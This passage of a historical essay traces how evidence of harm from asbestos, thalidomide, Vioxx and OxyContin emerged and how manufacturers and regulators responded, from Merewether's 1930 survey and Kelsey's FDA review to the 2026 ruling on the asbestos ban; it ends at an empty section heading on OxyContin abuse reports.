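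The evidence improved in the 1920s. Nellie Kershaw, a spinner at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale, died in 1924, and the pathologist William Cooke testified that mineral particles from asbestos had scarred her lungs and killed her. She also had tuberculosis, which made the cause easier to dispute. In 1928 doctors in Glasgow found an asbestos worker with scarred lungs and no tuberculosis, and the government ordered a survey.

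Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who worked every day in nearly pure asbestos dust. He found definite lung scarring in 95 of them. Merewether and Price (1930) published the results in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With scarred lungs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
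| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether had deliberately picked long-serving workers, so the overall figure of 26 percent was too high for the whole industry. He corrected it to a little under one in eight. But nearly everyone he examined was still working, so he missed people who had already left because they were ill. The amount of dust mattered as well as the years of exposure. Among people who had worked for 10 to 14 years, about 7 percent of those in the less dusty jobs, such as spinning, had scarred lungs, compared with 49 percent in the dustier ones. This evidence was much stronger than anything before it and put asbestosis beyond reasonable dispute. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation.

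### Warnings about cancer, 1935 to 1964

In 1935, doctors in South Carolina described a man with both asbestosis and lung cancer, but a single case proves little and few people paid attention. In 1949, Merewether reported that 31 of 235 people who had died with asbestosis also had lung cancer, or 13.2 percent. The share was only 1.3 percent among people with silicosis, a similar scarring disease caused by silica dust. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a 1975 lecture, treats this comparison as the point at which suspicion grew. Germany had already made asbestos lung cancer a compensable disease in 1943, on less evidence.

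In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among its workers. He found that men who had worked in the dust for 20 years or more had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him from publishing, but the paper came out in 1955.

In 1960, J. C. Wagner and his colleagues published evidence linking mesothelioma to asbestos. C. A. Sleggs, a physician in Kimberley, South Africa, had noticed that some patients with fluid around their lungs did not respond to tuberculosis drugs, and that these patients all came from the same direction, where the asbestos mines were. He and Wagner, a pathologist, traced the histories of 47 people with mesothelioma and found that all but two had been near asbestos. Many had never worked with it, and some had played on the waste dumps as children.

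Irving Selikoff, a physician in New Jersey, then studied workers who installed asbestos rather than those who manufactured it. The manufacturer refused him access to its records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. Of 392 insulators who had started at least 20 years earlier, 339 had asbestosis, and the group's lung cancer rate was seven times normal. Selikoff presented these results in New York in 1964. At the same conference, Molly Newhouse reported on 76 people with mesothelioma in London. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

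By then, published work had described the dangers to workers, their families and their neighbors. American companies' use of asbestos rose from about 190,000 metric tons in 1930, the year of Merewether and Price's report, to a peak of about 800,000 metric tons in 1973, nine years after Selikoff's presentation.

### What the manufacturers kept quiet

In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company. The trade magazine *Asbestos* had not covered asbestosis for years, at the companies' request, and its editor now wanted to print something about it. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," Simpson wrote. Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible.

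From 1936, a group of asbestos companies paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they controlled what it published. In 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, told them that most of a small group of mice had developed lung tumors after breathing asbestos. Gardner didn't think this proved that asbestos caused cancer and tried to raise money for a better experiment, but he died in 1946. The companies then had the laboratory remove the references to cancer from the report, which it published in 1951.

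Individual workers also weren't told about their own lung disease. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville physician, reviewed chest X-rays of some 700 men at the company's operation in Quebec. He advised the company not to tell men they had asbestosis as long as they weren't disabled, so that they could "live and work in peace" and the company could keep benefiting from their experience.

These documents emerged in American lawsuits, mostly in the late 1970s. Lilienfeld (1991) concluded in *The silence* that the industry and many of its insurers had systematically developed evidence about cancer and then suppressed it, and that exposure had killed hundreds of thousands of people. The suppression is well documented, but its effect on the number of deaths is harder to establish because so much of the evidence was public. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial on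 asbestosis in 1928 and, according to Ozonoff, accepted the link with lung cancer in 1949. Doctors and governments could have learned most of this in a library, but the shipyard insulators who breathed the dust were unlikely to.

### Lawsuits

Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, sued several manufacturers, and in 1973, after his death, a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favor. The court held that manufacturers must know what experts in their field know and must warn the people who use their products. Tens of thousands of claims followed. Johns-Manville, still profitable, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected. One of its former directors later argued that medical research, insistent warnings and a serious effort to reduce dust would have saved lives and probably the company.

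Before the lawsuits, Turner Brothers paid only a small part of the cost of asbestos disease. Its profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, and its compensation terms, which included £1 a week for some widows, had barely changed since the 1930s. In 1994 it arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims.

### The American ban of 1989 and its successor

In 1989 the EPA ordered a phase-out of most asbestos products. The manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the same appeals court that had ruled for Borel threw out most of the order in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The EPA had acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required it to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect the public. The judges found that the EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing, without properly considering the options in between, such as warning labels and stricter limits on exposure. They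 also thought some parts of the ban cost far too much. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

The judges had a point about those products, since most of the people who were going to die of asbestos had breathed it long before. But if the EPA had to evaluate every less restrictive measure before it could ban a proven carcinogen, it could hardly ban anything. Many uses stayed legal for decades. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

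The EPA tried again in March 2024 with a ban on chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. The rule gave chlorine manufacturers, the main importers, years to replace their asbestos filters. One manufacturer, Olin, had warned that a ban would worsen a chlorine shortage. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it was too weak.

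In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, a process that would take about 30 months. Some reports described the ban as suspended, but Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025) quoted a chemical-regulation lawyer who said companies still had to comply. The EPA dropped the plan in July, and the case went ahead. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, the court dismissed every challenge on November 19, 2026, because none of the groups had shown that the rule injured them or their members.

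The ban therefore stands, but no court has decided whether it is lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, partly because of how the agency had assessed the risk. The judges in the asbestos case declined to say what that decision means for other rules under the same law.

### Where asbestos is still in use

France banned asbestos in 1997, and the European Union followed with a deadline of 2005. Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. It has since closed its mines and also banned asbestos. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine it, though Brazil forbids its use at home and exports it. India is the largest buyer, mainly for cement roofing.

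The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. For the United States, Mondaq's *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused As Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* reports an estimate of 40,000 a year that anti-asbestos campaigners use. These totals are uncertain because lung cancer caused by asbestos looks like lung cancer caused by smoking. Mesothelioma is easier to count, and deaths from it will continue for decades even in countries that have stopped using asbestos.

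### Were dust limits a reasonable response?

Bartrip makes the best case for the British authorities. The industry was small, with 3,762 workers in the 1921 census, and asbestosis developed slowly and looked like tuberculosis. The leading textbooks on occupational disease barely mentioned asbestos, and a chest specialist who searched the standard works in 1929 found nothing. After a clear case appeared in 1928, the government completed a survey within two years and introduced regulations within three. Merewether expected that suppressing the dust would greatly reduce the disease in about a decade and eventually almost eliminate it. Bartrip (2004), in *History of asbestos related disease*, adds that the rules appeared to have worked until the 1960s.

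This is a fairly good defense of the decision to regulate dust in 1931, when nobody had yet linked asbestos to cancer, but it is weaker for the years before. Thomas Legge, the medical inspector who had examined Deane's dust under the microscope, later wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention were badly missed". Bartrip reads this as hindsight, but the story of Murray's patient could have been checked at the time.

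The rules also fell short of the evidence behind them. Merewether had written that factories needed to bring dust *below* the level found in spinning, but the committee of inspectors and manufacturers that worked out the details required controls only where dust exceeded that level. Yet eight of the 17 spinners in the survey who had worked for 15 years or more had scarred lungs. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect the insulators whom Selikoff later studied. The government brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

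Because asbestos diseases took decades to appear, the rules looked more effective than they were. Factories kept getting cleaner, so a company could always blame current illnesses on the dust of 20 years earlier. Murray had made this argument in 1906, and researchers made it again in 1964 about the Rochdale factory Doll had studied. It was sometimes partly true, but nobody could test it until another 20 years had passed, and by then conditions had changed again.

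The defense fails after 1955, because by then the government and the manufacturers had Doll's result. By 1964 they also knew that brief contact could kill people who had never entered a factory, and no factory dust limit could protect those people. Britain's next limit, in 1969, still took no account of cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at the level it allowed. Substitutes already existed for some uses, and many American oil refineries had insulated with mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 could have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands.

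## Thalidomide: sold in dozens of countries, refused in the United States

Thalidomide did its worst damage to embryos within weeks, whereas asbestos takes decades to make people ill, and the damage was visible at birth. Even so, the sedative stayed on sale in West Germany for four years and reached 46 countries. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up its approval until doctors elsewhere had discovered the harm it caused. The case therefore allows a rough comparison of one drug under different rules.

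### What Grünenthal tested and what it claimed

Chemie Grünenthal, a family company that made penicillin, launched thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan. West Germany then had no effective drug law, so the company did not have to convince any outsider that the drug was safe. Customers could buy it without a prescription.

The evidence that thalidomide was safe came mainly from rodents, which survived even very high doses. By contrast, an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill. But as Kelsey explains in *Autobiographical Reflections*, animals absorb thalidomide very poorly when they swallow it, so the rodents may have survived mainly because little of the drug got into their bodies.

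In its leaflets, Grünenthal recommended the drug for complaints as varied as poor concentration, premature ejaculation, tuberculosis and fear of medical examinations. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, it also recommended the drug for pregnant women. Distillers, a drinks company that sold thalidomide in Britain from 1958, presented it as a harmless replacement for barbiturates, especially in pregnancy. Doctors received free packets to hand out for morning sickness, although nobody had tested the drug's effects on human embryos.

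Some of the testing on people took place after thalidomide went on sale. The University of Augsburg's *Contribution to the reappraisal of the thalidomide study* describes how, in 1959 and 1960, a sanatorium in Wittlich gave the drug to 302 children aged 2 to 14 who had tuberculosis, to keep them still during bed rest.

Grünenthal has always maintained that it met the standards of its day, arguing that no one then tested drugs on fetuses. The journalist Harold Evans, among others, disputed this, according to the New Statesman. Even if Grünenthal is right, its defense explains only why it didn't know whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, not why it recommended the drug to pregnant women anyway.

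### The first signal: damaged nerves

From 1959, doctors reported that some adults who had taken thalidomide for a long time had peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the hands and feet from nerve damage. Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner, described it in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* of December 31, 1960. His patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years. Their feet tingled first and then their hands, and some had leg cramps at night or were slightly unsteady. The symptoms eased after they stopped taking it.

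A criminal trial over Grünenthal's handling of such reports opened in 1968. According to The Sydney Morning Herald, company men were accused of lying to doctors who asked questions, trying to suppress the reports when they became too insistent to ignore, and paying other doctors to write favorable ones. The nine defendants denied this and said they had acted promptly. The court ended the case in December 1970 without convicting anyone.

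*Contergan* (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017) cites company estimates that 350,000 people a day were taking thalidomide at the end of 1959, about 700,000 in October 1960 and about a million a year later. By then only aspirin sold better in West Germany. German doctors first published on nerve damage from the drug in May 1961, and *Der Spiegel* covered it that August, but neither prompted much public discussion. European labels eventually carried a warning, and Kelsey later learned that the nerve damage was the main reason Germany made the drug prescription-only.

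### The second harm: deformed and dead children

On Christmas Day 1956, before thalidomide's launch, the wife of a Grünenthal employee gave birth to a girl without ears. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, her husband had brought samples of the drug home for her during the pregnancy. One birth is weak evidence that the drug was harmful, because a few children have always been born with deformities. Associated Press (2012) dates the first warning from a gynecologist to 1959, which would make the company's later conduct much worse. However, Michael Magazanik, a lawyer who has written about the case, says in The Conversation's *Nazis, lies and spying private detectives* that nobody really identified the surge in malformations until early 1961.

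In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German physician and geneticist, connected the surge in birth defects to thalidomide. A German Sunday newspaper reported the suspected link on November 26, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug from the German market that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently suspected the same link and published his suspicion in *The Lancet* in December. The drug stayed on sale in some other countries into 1962.

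The children typically had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing and the hands or feet attach almost directly to the trunk. Many had damaged ears, eyes or hearts, and many died young. Nerve damage depended on the dose and usually followed months of use, but a single tablet could harm an embryo if taken during a short period of development. *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* puts that period between days 20 and 36.

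The cause of the malformations took a long time to find, partly because a woman might have taken a few tablets eight months before the birth, felt nothing worse than drowsiness, and forgotten about them. West Germany also did not require doctors to report the malformations.

False information about the United States caused further delay. H. Weicker, a German doctor investigating the deformities, wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had also seen an increase. Only a center in Cincinnati, where the American distributor was based, reported some cases. According to Kelsey, Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was sold in the United States, and a letter from Grünenthal gave the same impression. He reasoned that a drug sold in both countries could not explain an epidemic in only one. If he had known that American pharmacies did not sell it, the comparison would have strongly suggested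 that thalidomide was the cause.

### What the first signal called for

The nerve damage did not show that thalidomide deformed children, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for failing to deduce the deformities from it. The obvious response, limiting each prescription to a few weeks, would have protected patients' nerves but done little to prevent the deformities, because one night's dose could still injure an embryo.

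But the first warning sign did disprove the claim that the drug was practically non-toxic, on which its sales depended. A reasonable reader would have asked who else was taking the drug because of that claim, and pregnant women were an obvious answer. Grünenthal could have stopped recommending it to them the same week, though it would have lost some sales. It could also have asked maternity clinics about the babies of women who took it early in pregnancy. That might have been more useful than another rodent study, since species react differently to thalidomide.

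This isn't only clear in hindsight, because Kelsey drew much the same inference from Florence's letter in 1961.

### How Kelsey held up the application

The United States reviewed the safety of new drugs because of an earlier disaster. In 1937 the Massengill company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, which poisoned people who took it. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts that the company had broken the law only by calling the product an elixir when it contained no alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that gave the FDA power to review the safety of drugs before they were sold.

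One weakness of the law was that an application was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days of receiving it. To prevent this, officials had to write to the company and list specific deficiencies. When the company resubmitted with more data, a new 60-day period began.

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied on September 12, 1960. Warsh (2018) notes that glowing reports from Europe made the application look routine. Kelsey had started work on August 1, and her supervisors gave it to her because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

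Kelsey and two colleagues found problems with Merrell's application. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and caught mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how much of the drug the body absorbed. Kelsey reviewed the trials on people. She recalled about 30 doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to studies, which did not support Merrell's claims. The FDA declared the application incomplete. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found that incomplete too.

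In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey read Florence's letter, which had reached her office late, probably because of a mail strike. The FDA wrote to Merrell asking for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, the company's representative, admitted that he had seen the letter too, though he had not mentioned it in earlier phone calls. He went to Europe and came back thinking that the nerve damage was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. The FDA asked him for documents and told him to question the American doctors who had given the drug to patients for long periods. Several more cases of nerve damage turned up.

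In April Merrell also argued that people could not kill themselves with thalidomide as they could with barbiturates. Kelsey saw some truth in this but thought it did not outweigh what was still unknown about the drug. In a letter on May 25, she wrote that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it frankly. Murray thought the letter slightly libelous.

The nerve damage also led her to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. She had once studied quinine and embryos, and FDA pediatricians had recently become worried about drugs that newborns could not break down. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It would not do a longer study but agreed to print a warning against taking the drug in pregnancy, since nobody knew its effects.

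Murray grew more frustrated because sedatives apparently sold best at Christmas, and the company had already missed one Christmas season. In September 1961 Merrell held a conference with its own investigators, and Kelsey found it an ordeal to face experts the company had picked. They stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. On November 30 Murray called to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug. Merrell withdrew its application the following March, so the FDA never had to make a final decision.

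### The tablets that reached Americans anyway

The 1938 law regulated sales much more tightly than trials. A company could give doctors an unapproved drug for "investigational" use without telling the FDA how many were taking part. Merrell had given Kelsey a list of 30 or 40 investigators. In April 1962 it supplied the full list, which had more than 1,000 names.

Merrell had used this wider distribution largely as advertising. It told doctors that the drug would soon be on the market and that they need not bother much with records. Nearly 20,000 Americans took the tablets, including several hundred pregnant women, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

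In December 1961 Merrell wrote to warn the investigators it had named in its application, but the other doctors who had been given the drug heard nothing until at least late February 1962. That April Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, showed Kelsey photographs of deformed children that she had brought back from six weeks in Germany. The FDA then demanded the full list of doctors and sent inspectors to collect their remaining tablets.

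### Comparing the countries

| Country | How people got thalidomide | Children affected |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | On sale from 1957, at first without a prescription | About 5,000 |
| Britain | On sale from 1958 | More than 500 |
| United States | Trial tablets, or tablets from abroad | At least 17 |

Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The national counts are not strictly comparable. The German estimate includes many children who died young, and the foundation that supports the survivors had registered only 2,646 people by 2016. The British figure is the number of people the Thalidomide Trust has helped, while a 1973 settlement with Distillers covered 429 children. In the United States, the FDA linked ten cases to trial tablets and at least seven to tablets from abroad, but Kelsey did not claim that the agency had found every case. Nobody knows how many miscarriages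 the drug caused.

The United States had more than three times as many people as West Germany, so the German rate would have meant about 16,000 affected American children. The British rate would have meant fewer than 2,000. The German rate in particular probably overstates what Kelsey prevented, because even automatic approval in November 1960 would have allowed only about a year of sales before the withdrawal. Still, the delay probably spared at least hundreds of children, and perhaps thousands.

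### Was Kelsey lucky?

Kelsey did not foresee missing arms and legs. She said years later that Murray's call had surprised her and that her objections had been largely theoretical. Her admission is believable despite the delay, because people usually come to remember having known all along.

She was also lucky in other ways. Merrell's application was poor, and she thought this was perhaps because the drug's success in Europe made approval look certain. If the application had contained 30 competent studies, thalidomide might have gone on sale before Florence's letter appeared. By autumn 1961 Merrell and the FDA were not far from agreement. Merrell was willing to print warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy, and the FDA had used similar disclaimers before. If Lenz had needed another six months, Americans might have been buying thalidomide with a warning on the label. The warning would have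 protected some women, but the drug can harm an embryo before many women know they are pregnant.

The usual reply is that requiring proof of safety works even if nobody predicts the harm. Kelsey only had to notice that Merrell could not show the drug was safe in pregnancy, not foresee that it would cause phocomelia. Pharmacies could not sell the drug while the company looked for evidence.

This is mostly right, but the decisive evidence came from European children, and Merrell's own studies had not found it. If every country had waited for proof, someone would still have had to look for harm to embryos, and a study in rodents might have missed it. Requiring proof therefore protects people best when the regulator asks about the right group, even if it has the wrong injury in mind. Kelsey was lucky that the news from Germany came when it did, but she had good reasons to ask about pregnancy.

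### The 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten the drug laws, partly because of high prices. The thalidomide story ended the deadlock in Congress, which unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962, without his price controls.

The amendments ended automatic approval. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, and the agency had 180 days instead of 60 to review an application. Companies also had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. This requirement was a major change, but it would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug was an effective sedative.

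The new rules on trials addressed the gap that Merrell had used. Before giving a new drug to anyone, a company had to send the FDA its animal data, its plans for the trial and the names of the doctors who would take part. It also had to report alarming side effects immediately. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that doctors get patients' consent, after asking whether people knew when they were taking experimental drugs.

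Kelsey became head of the FDA branch that reviewed these plans. The rules did not work perfectly. A few years later, companies distributed another experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, to large numbers of doctors, and the FDA again learned the doctors' names only afterwards.

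## Vioxx and OxyContin: drugs kept on the market after safety signals

Kelsey could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies because its maker had not shown that it was safe, as the law required. The FDA approved two later painkillers, OxyContin in 1995 and Vioxx in 1999, under the stricter drug law of 1962. The important evidence of harm from both drugs came after doctors had started prescribing them. Merck kept selling Vioxx for four years after a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it. A reformulated version of OxyContin is still on sale.

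### How Vioxx worked, and why it might harm the heart

Merck designed Vioxx, its brand name for rofecoxib, to relieve arthritis without damaging the stomach. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX). COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue and contributes to pain and swelling. COX-1 is active all the time and helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it for long periods can lead to bleeding ulcers. Vioxx blocked COX-2 but had little effect on COX-1.

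The two enzymes also affect blood clotting. COX-1 helps platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, make thromboxane, which causes them to clump. COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and prevents clumping. A drug that reduced prostacyclin but not thromboxane could therefore make clots more likely, and a clot in a heart artery can cause a heart attack.

Researchers had known since the mid-1990s that rofecoxib (Vioxx) reduced prostacyclin. This was a good reason to count heart attacks carefully, though it didn't prove that Vioxx caused them, since many plausible mechanisms turn out not to matter in patients.

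### The VIGOR trial

Merck ran the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research (VIGOR) trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 milligrams of Vioxx once a day or 500 milligrams of naproxen twice a day. The drugs worked about equally well against arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut damage, but people taking it had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen.

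| | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,047 | 4,029 |
| Heart attacks in the published paper | 17 (0.42%) | 4 (0.10%) |
| Heart attacks in the FDA's files | 20 (0.49%) | 4 (0.10%) |

The VIGOR paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients because it reduces thromboxane, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show on its own whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

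Merck's explanation was possible, but naproxen would have had to be remarkably good for the heart. If Vioxx had no effect, 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group against 4 in the naproxen group would mean that naproxen prevented 80 percent of them. Allowing for chance, it would still have had to prevent at least 41 percent. Researchers later combined 11 observational studies and found that naproxen prevented about 14 percent of heart attacks, and probably no more than 25 percent. The studies Merck funded found more protection than the others.

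Most of those studies appeared in 2002 or later, so nobody could have used them to refute Merck in 2000. But Merck had no large placebo-controlled trial of naproxen to support its explanation either. Its data had two possible explanations, and Merck publicly adopted the one that let it keep selling the drug. Some of its staff were less sure in private. In emails that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2004, a senior Merck researcher wrote that the risk was "clearly there". Merck also gave its sales representatives a document titled "Dodge Ball Vioxx" about answering doctors' questions.

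### The missing heart attacks

The published paper left out three heart attacks, all in people taking Vioxx. A Merck memo dated July 5, 2000, shows that at least two of the authors knew about them more than four months before publication. The memo emerged in a lawsuit in November 2005. The next month, *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, disclosed the omission. Curfman also said that a Merck editor had deleted data on heart attacks and deaths from a draft two days before the authors submitted it, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*.

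Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cutoff date it had set in advance, and did not materially change the conclusions. Including them raised the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5. Curfman answered that they undermined one of the conclusions, that Vioxx endangered only people already at high risk of a heart attack. Curfman's point seems more important, because a doctor could have used that conclusion to decide who could safely take the drug.

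Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in August 2000, and the agency published the full count the following February. But most doctors read journals rather than the FDA's files.

A later Merck trial had a similar problem. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critique of ghostwriting in medicine, reports that the 2003 paper on the ADVANTAGE trial omitted the deaths of some participants. The 2003 paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, wrote the first draft of the paper, and sent it to him for editing.

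### The label change and the withdrawal

Outside scientists urged the FDA to demand a new safety trial. The agency asked only for precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The new Vioxx label came out in April 2002, almost two years after Merck reported the heart attacks. It listed the heart attacks as a precaution, alongside the drug's benefits for the stomach.

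The evidence that ended sales came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could stop polyps from growing back in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, there were 46 harmful blood clots in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, the naproxen explanation could not account for the difference. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, saying that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. By then about 80 million people had taken the drug, which had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003.

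### When the risk became detectable

Five weeks later Peter Jüni, an epidemiologist at the University of Bern, and his colleagues published a cumulative meta-analysis. They added 18 Merck-sponsored trials one at a time, in the order the results became available, and recalculated the combined risk at each step. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among the 20,742 patients in these trials. People on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of those on placebo or other painkillers (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials barely changed the estimate. Jüni's team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. They also found about the same risk in short trials as in long ones, which contradicted Merck's claim about the first 18 months.

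This analysis's main weakness is its heavy reliance on trials against naproxen, in which Vioxx nearly tripled the risk of heart attack. Against placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, almost no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12. Jüni's team tested whether the choice of comparison drug mattered and found that chance could explain the gap. With only 64 heart attacks in total, however, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Merck's own pooled analyses had found either no increase in risk or an increase only against naproxen.

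Joseph Ross and his colleagues later avoided this problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. They counted deaths as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clots. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* gives their estimates of the relative risk at four dates:

| Data available by | Relative risk on Vioxx |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 |
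| September 2004 | 1.43 |

The first estimate could still have been due to chance, and the drop to 1.35 suggests that it was too high. By April 2002, the month of the label change, the increase was smaller than first estimated but hard to dismiss.

The risk took longer to detect in patient records. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a study of British patients, found a statistically significant increase in cardiovascular risk only after Vioxx had been on sale for three years. But it estimated the increase at 48 percent after two years and 46 percent after three. The estimate had hardly changed, but the researchers had more patients by then, so waiting for statistical significance partly meant waiting for more people to have heart attacks.

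Withdrawing Vioxx in 2000 would have been defensible, but Jüni's team makes the decision look more obvious than it was. The case was already strong that year for a plain warning and a trial designed to measure the heart risk. By 2002 Merck had enough placebo data to justify withdrawing the drug, or at least restricting it to people with healthy hearts and vulnerable stomachs.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

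Doctors prescribed Vioxx to people with heart disease, whom the trials had mostly excluded. In Tennessee's Medicaid program, more than 40 percent of Vioxx users had a history of cardiovascular disease, and users had heart attacks at eight times the rate of the trial patients. If Vioxx multiplied both groups' risk by the same factor, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like the trial patients, but one for every 70 people like the Tennessee users.

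In 2005, FDA safety researcher David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites his estimate as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Such totals come from multiplying a relative risk by the number of users and by their usual rate of heart attacks without the drug, so an error in any of the three changes the total. The true number is very unlikely to be small, though it could be well below Graham's range.

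In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault. The settlement was slightly less than two years of the drug's sales at the 2003 rate.

### What Purdue claimed about OxyContin

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue Pharma, owned by the Sackler family, already sold a slow-release morphine called MS Contin. The company developed OxyContin because the patents on MS Contin were going to expire, according to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*.

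In 1995, the FDA approved a label for OxyContin stating that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The label did not specify who believed this or on what evidence. The rationale was that people who misuse opioids want a sudden high, which a tablet that releases its drug over 12 hours does not provide. This is reasonable for tablets swallowed whole, but anyone who crushed one got most of a 12-hour dose at once, which made OxyContin more attractive to misuse than weaker tablets. By the time of the launch, tests had shown that crushing a tablet could extract 68 percent of the drug, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*.

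Purdue also told doctors that far fewer than 1 percent of patients became addicted. Alpert, Evans and colleagues point out in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021) that this claim relied heavily on a 100-word letter published in a medical journal in 1980. The letter was about patients who had received opioids in hospital, so it was not evidence of the addiction risk for people who took strong tablets at home for months.

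### How Purdue sold it

Doctors had mostly reserved strong opioids for cancer and pain after surgery. Purdue wanted family doctors to prescribe OxyContin for chronic pain from other causes, such as back problems, because far more people have it. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the company expanded its sales force from 318 to 671 and its list of doctors from 33,000 to 94,000. Sales representatives earned an average salary of $55,000, plus annual bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000.

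Purdue also held pain conferences for more than 5,000 doctors, nurses and pharmacists and recruited speakers there. It gave out branded gifts and coupons for new patients, and used promotional videos it had not submitted to the FDA for review, according to *Health(care) in the Crisis*.

OxyContin sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000, and prescriptions from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001. Purdue was only partly responsible. Medical organizations were also telling doctors to take pain more seriously, and many patients did need better treatment.

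### The reports of abuse, and who saw them

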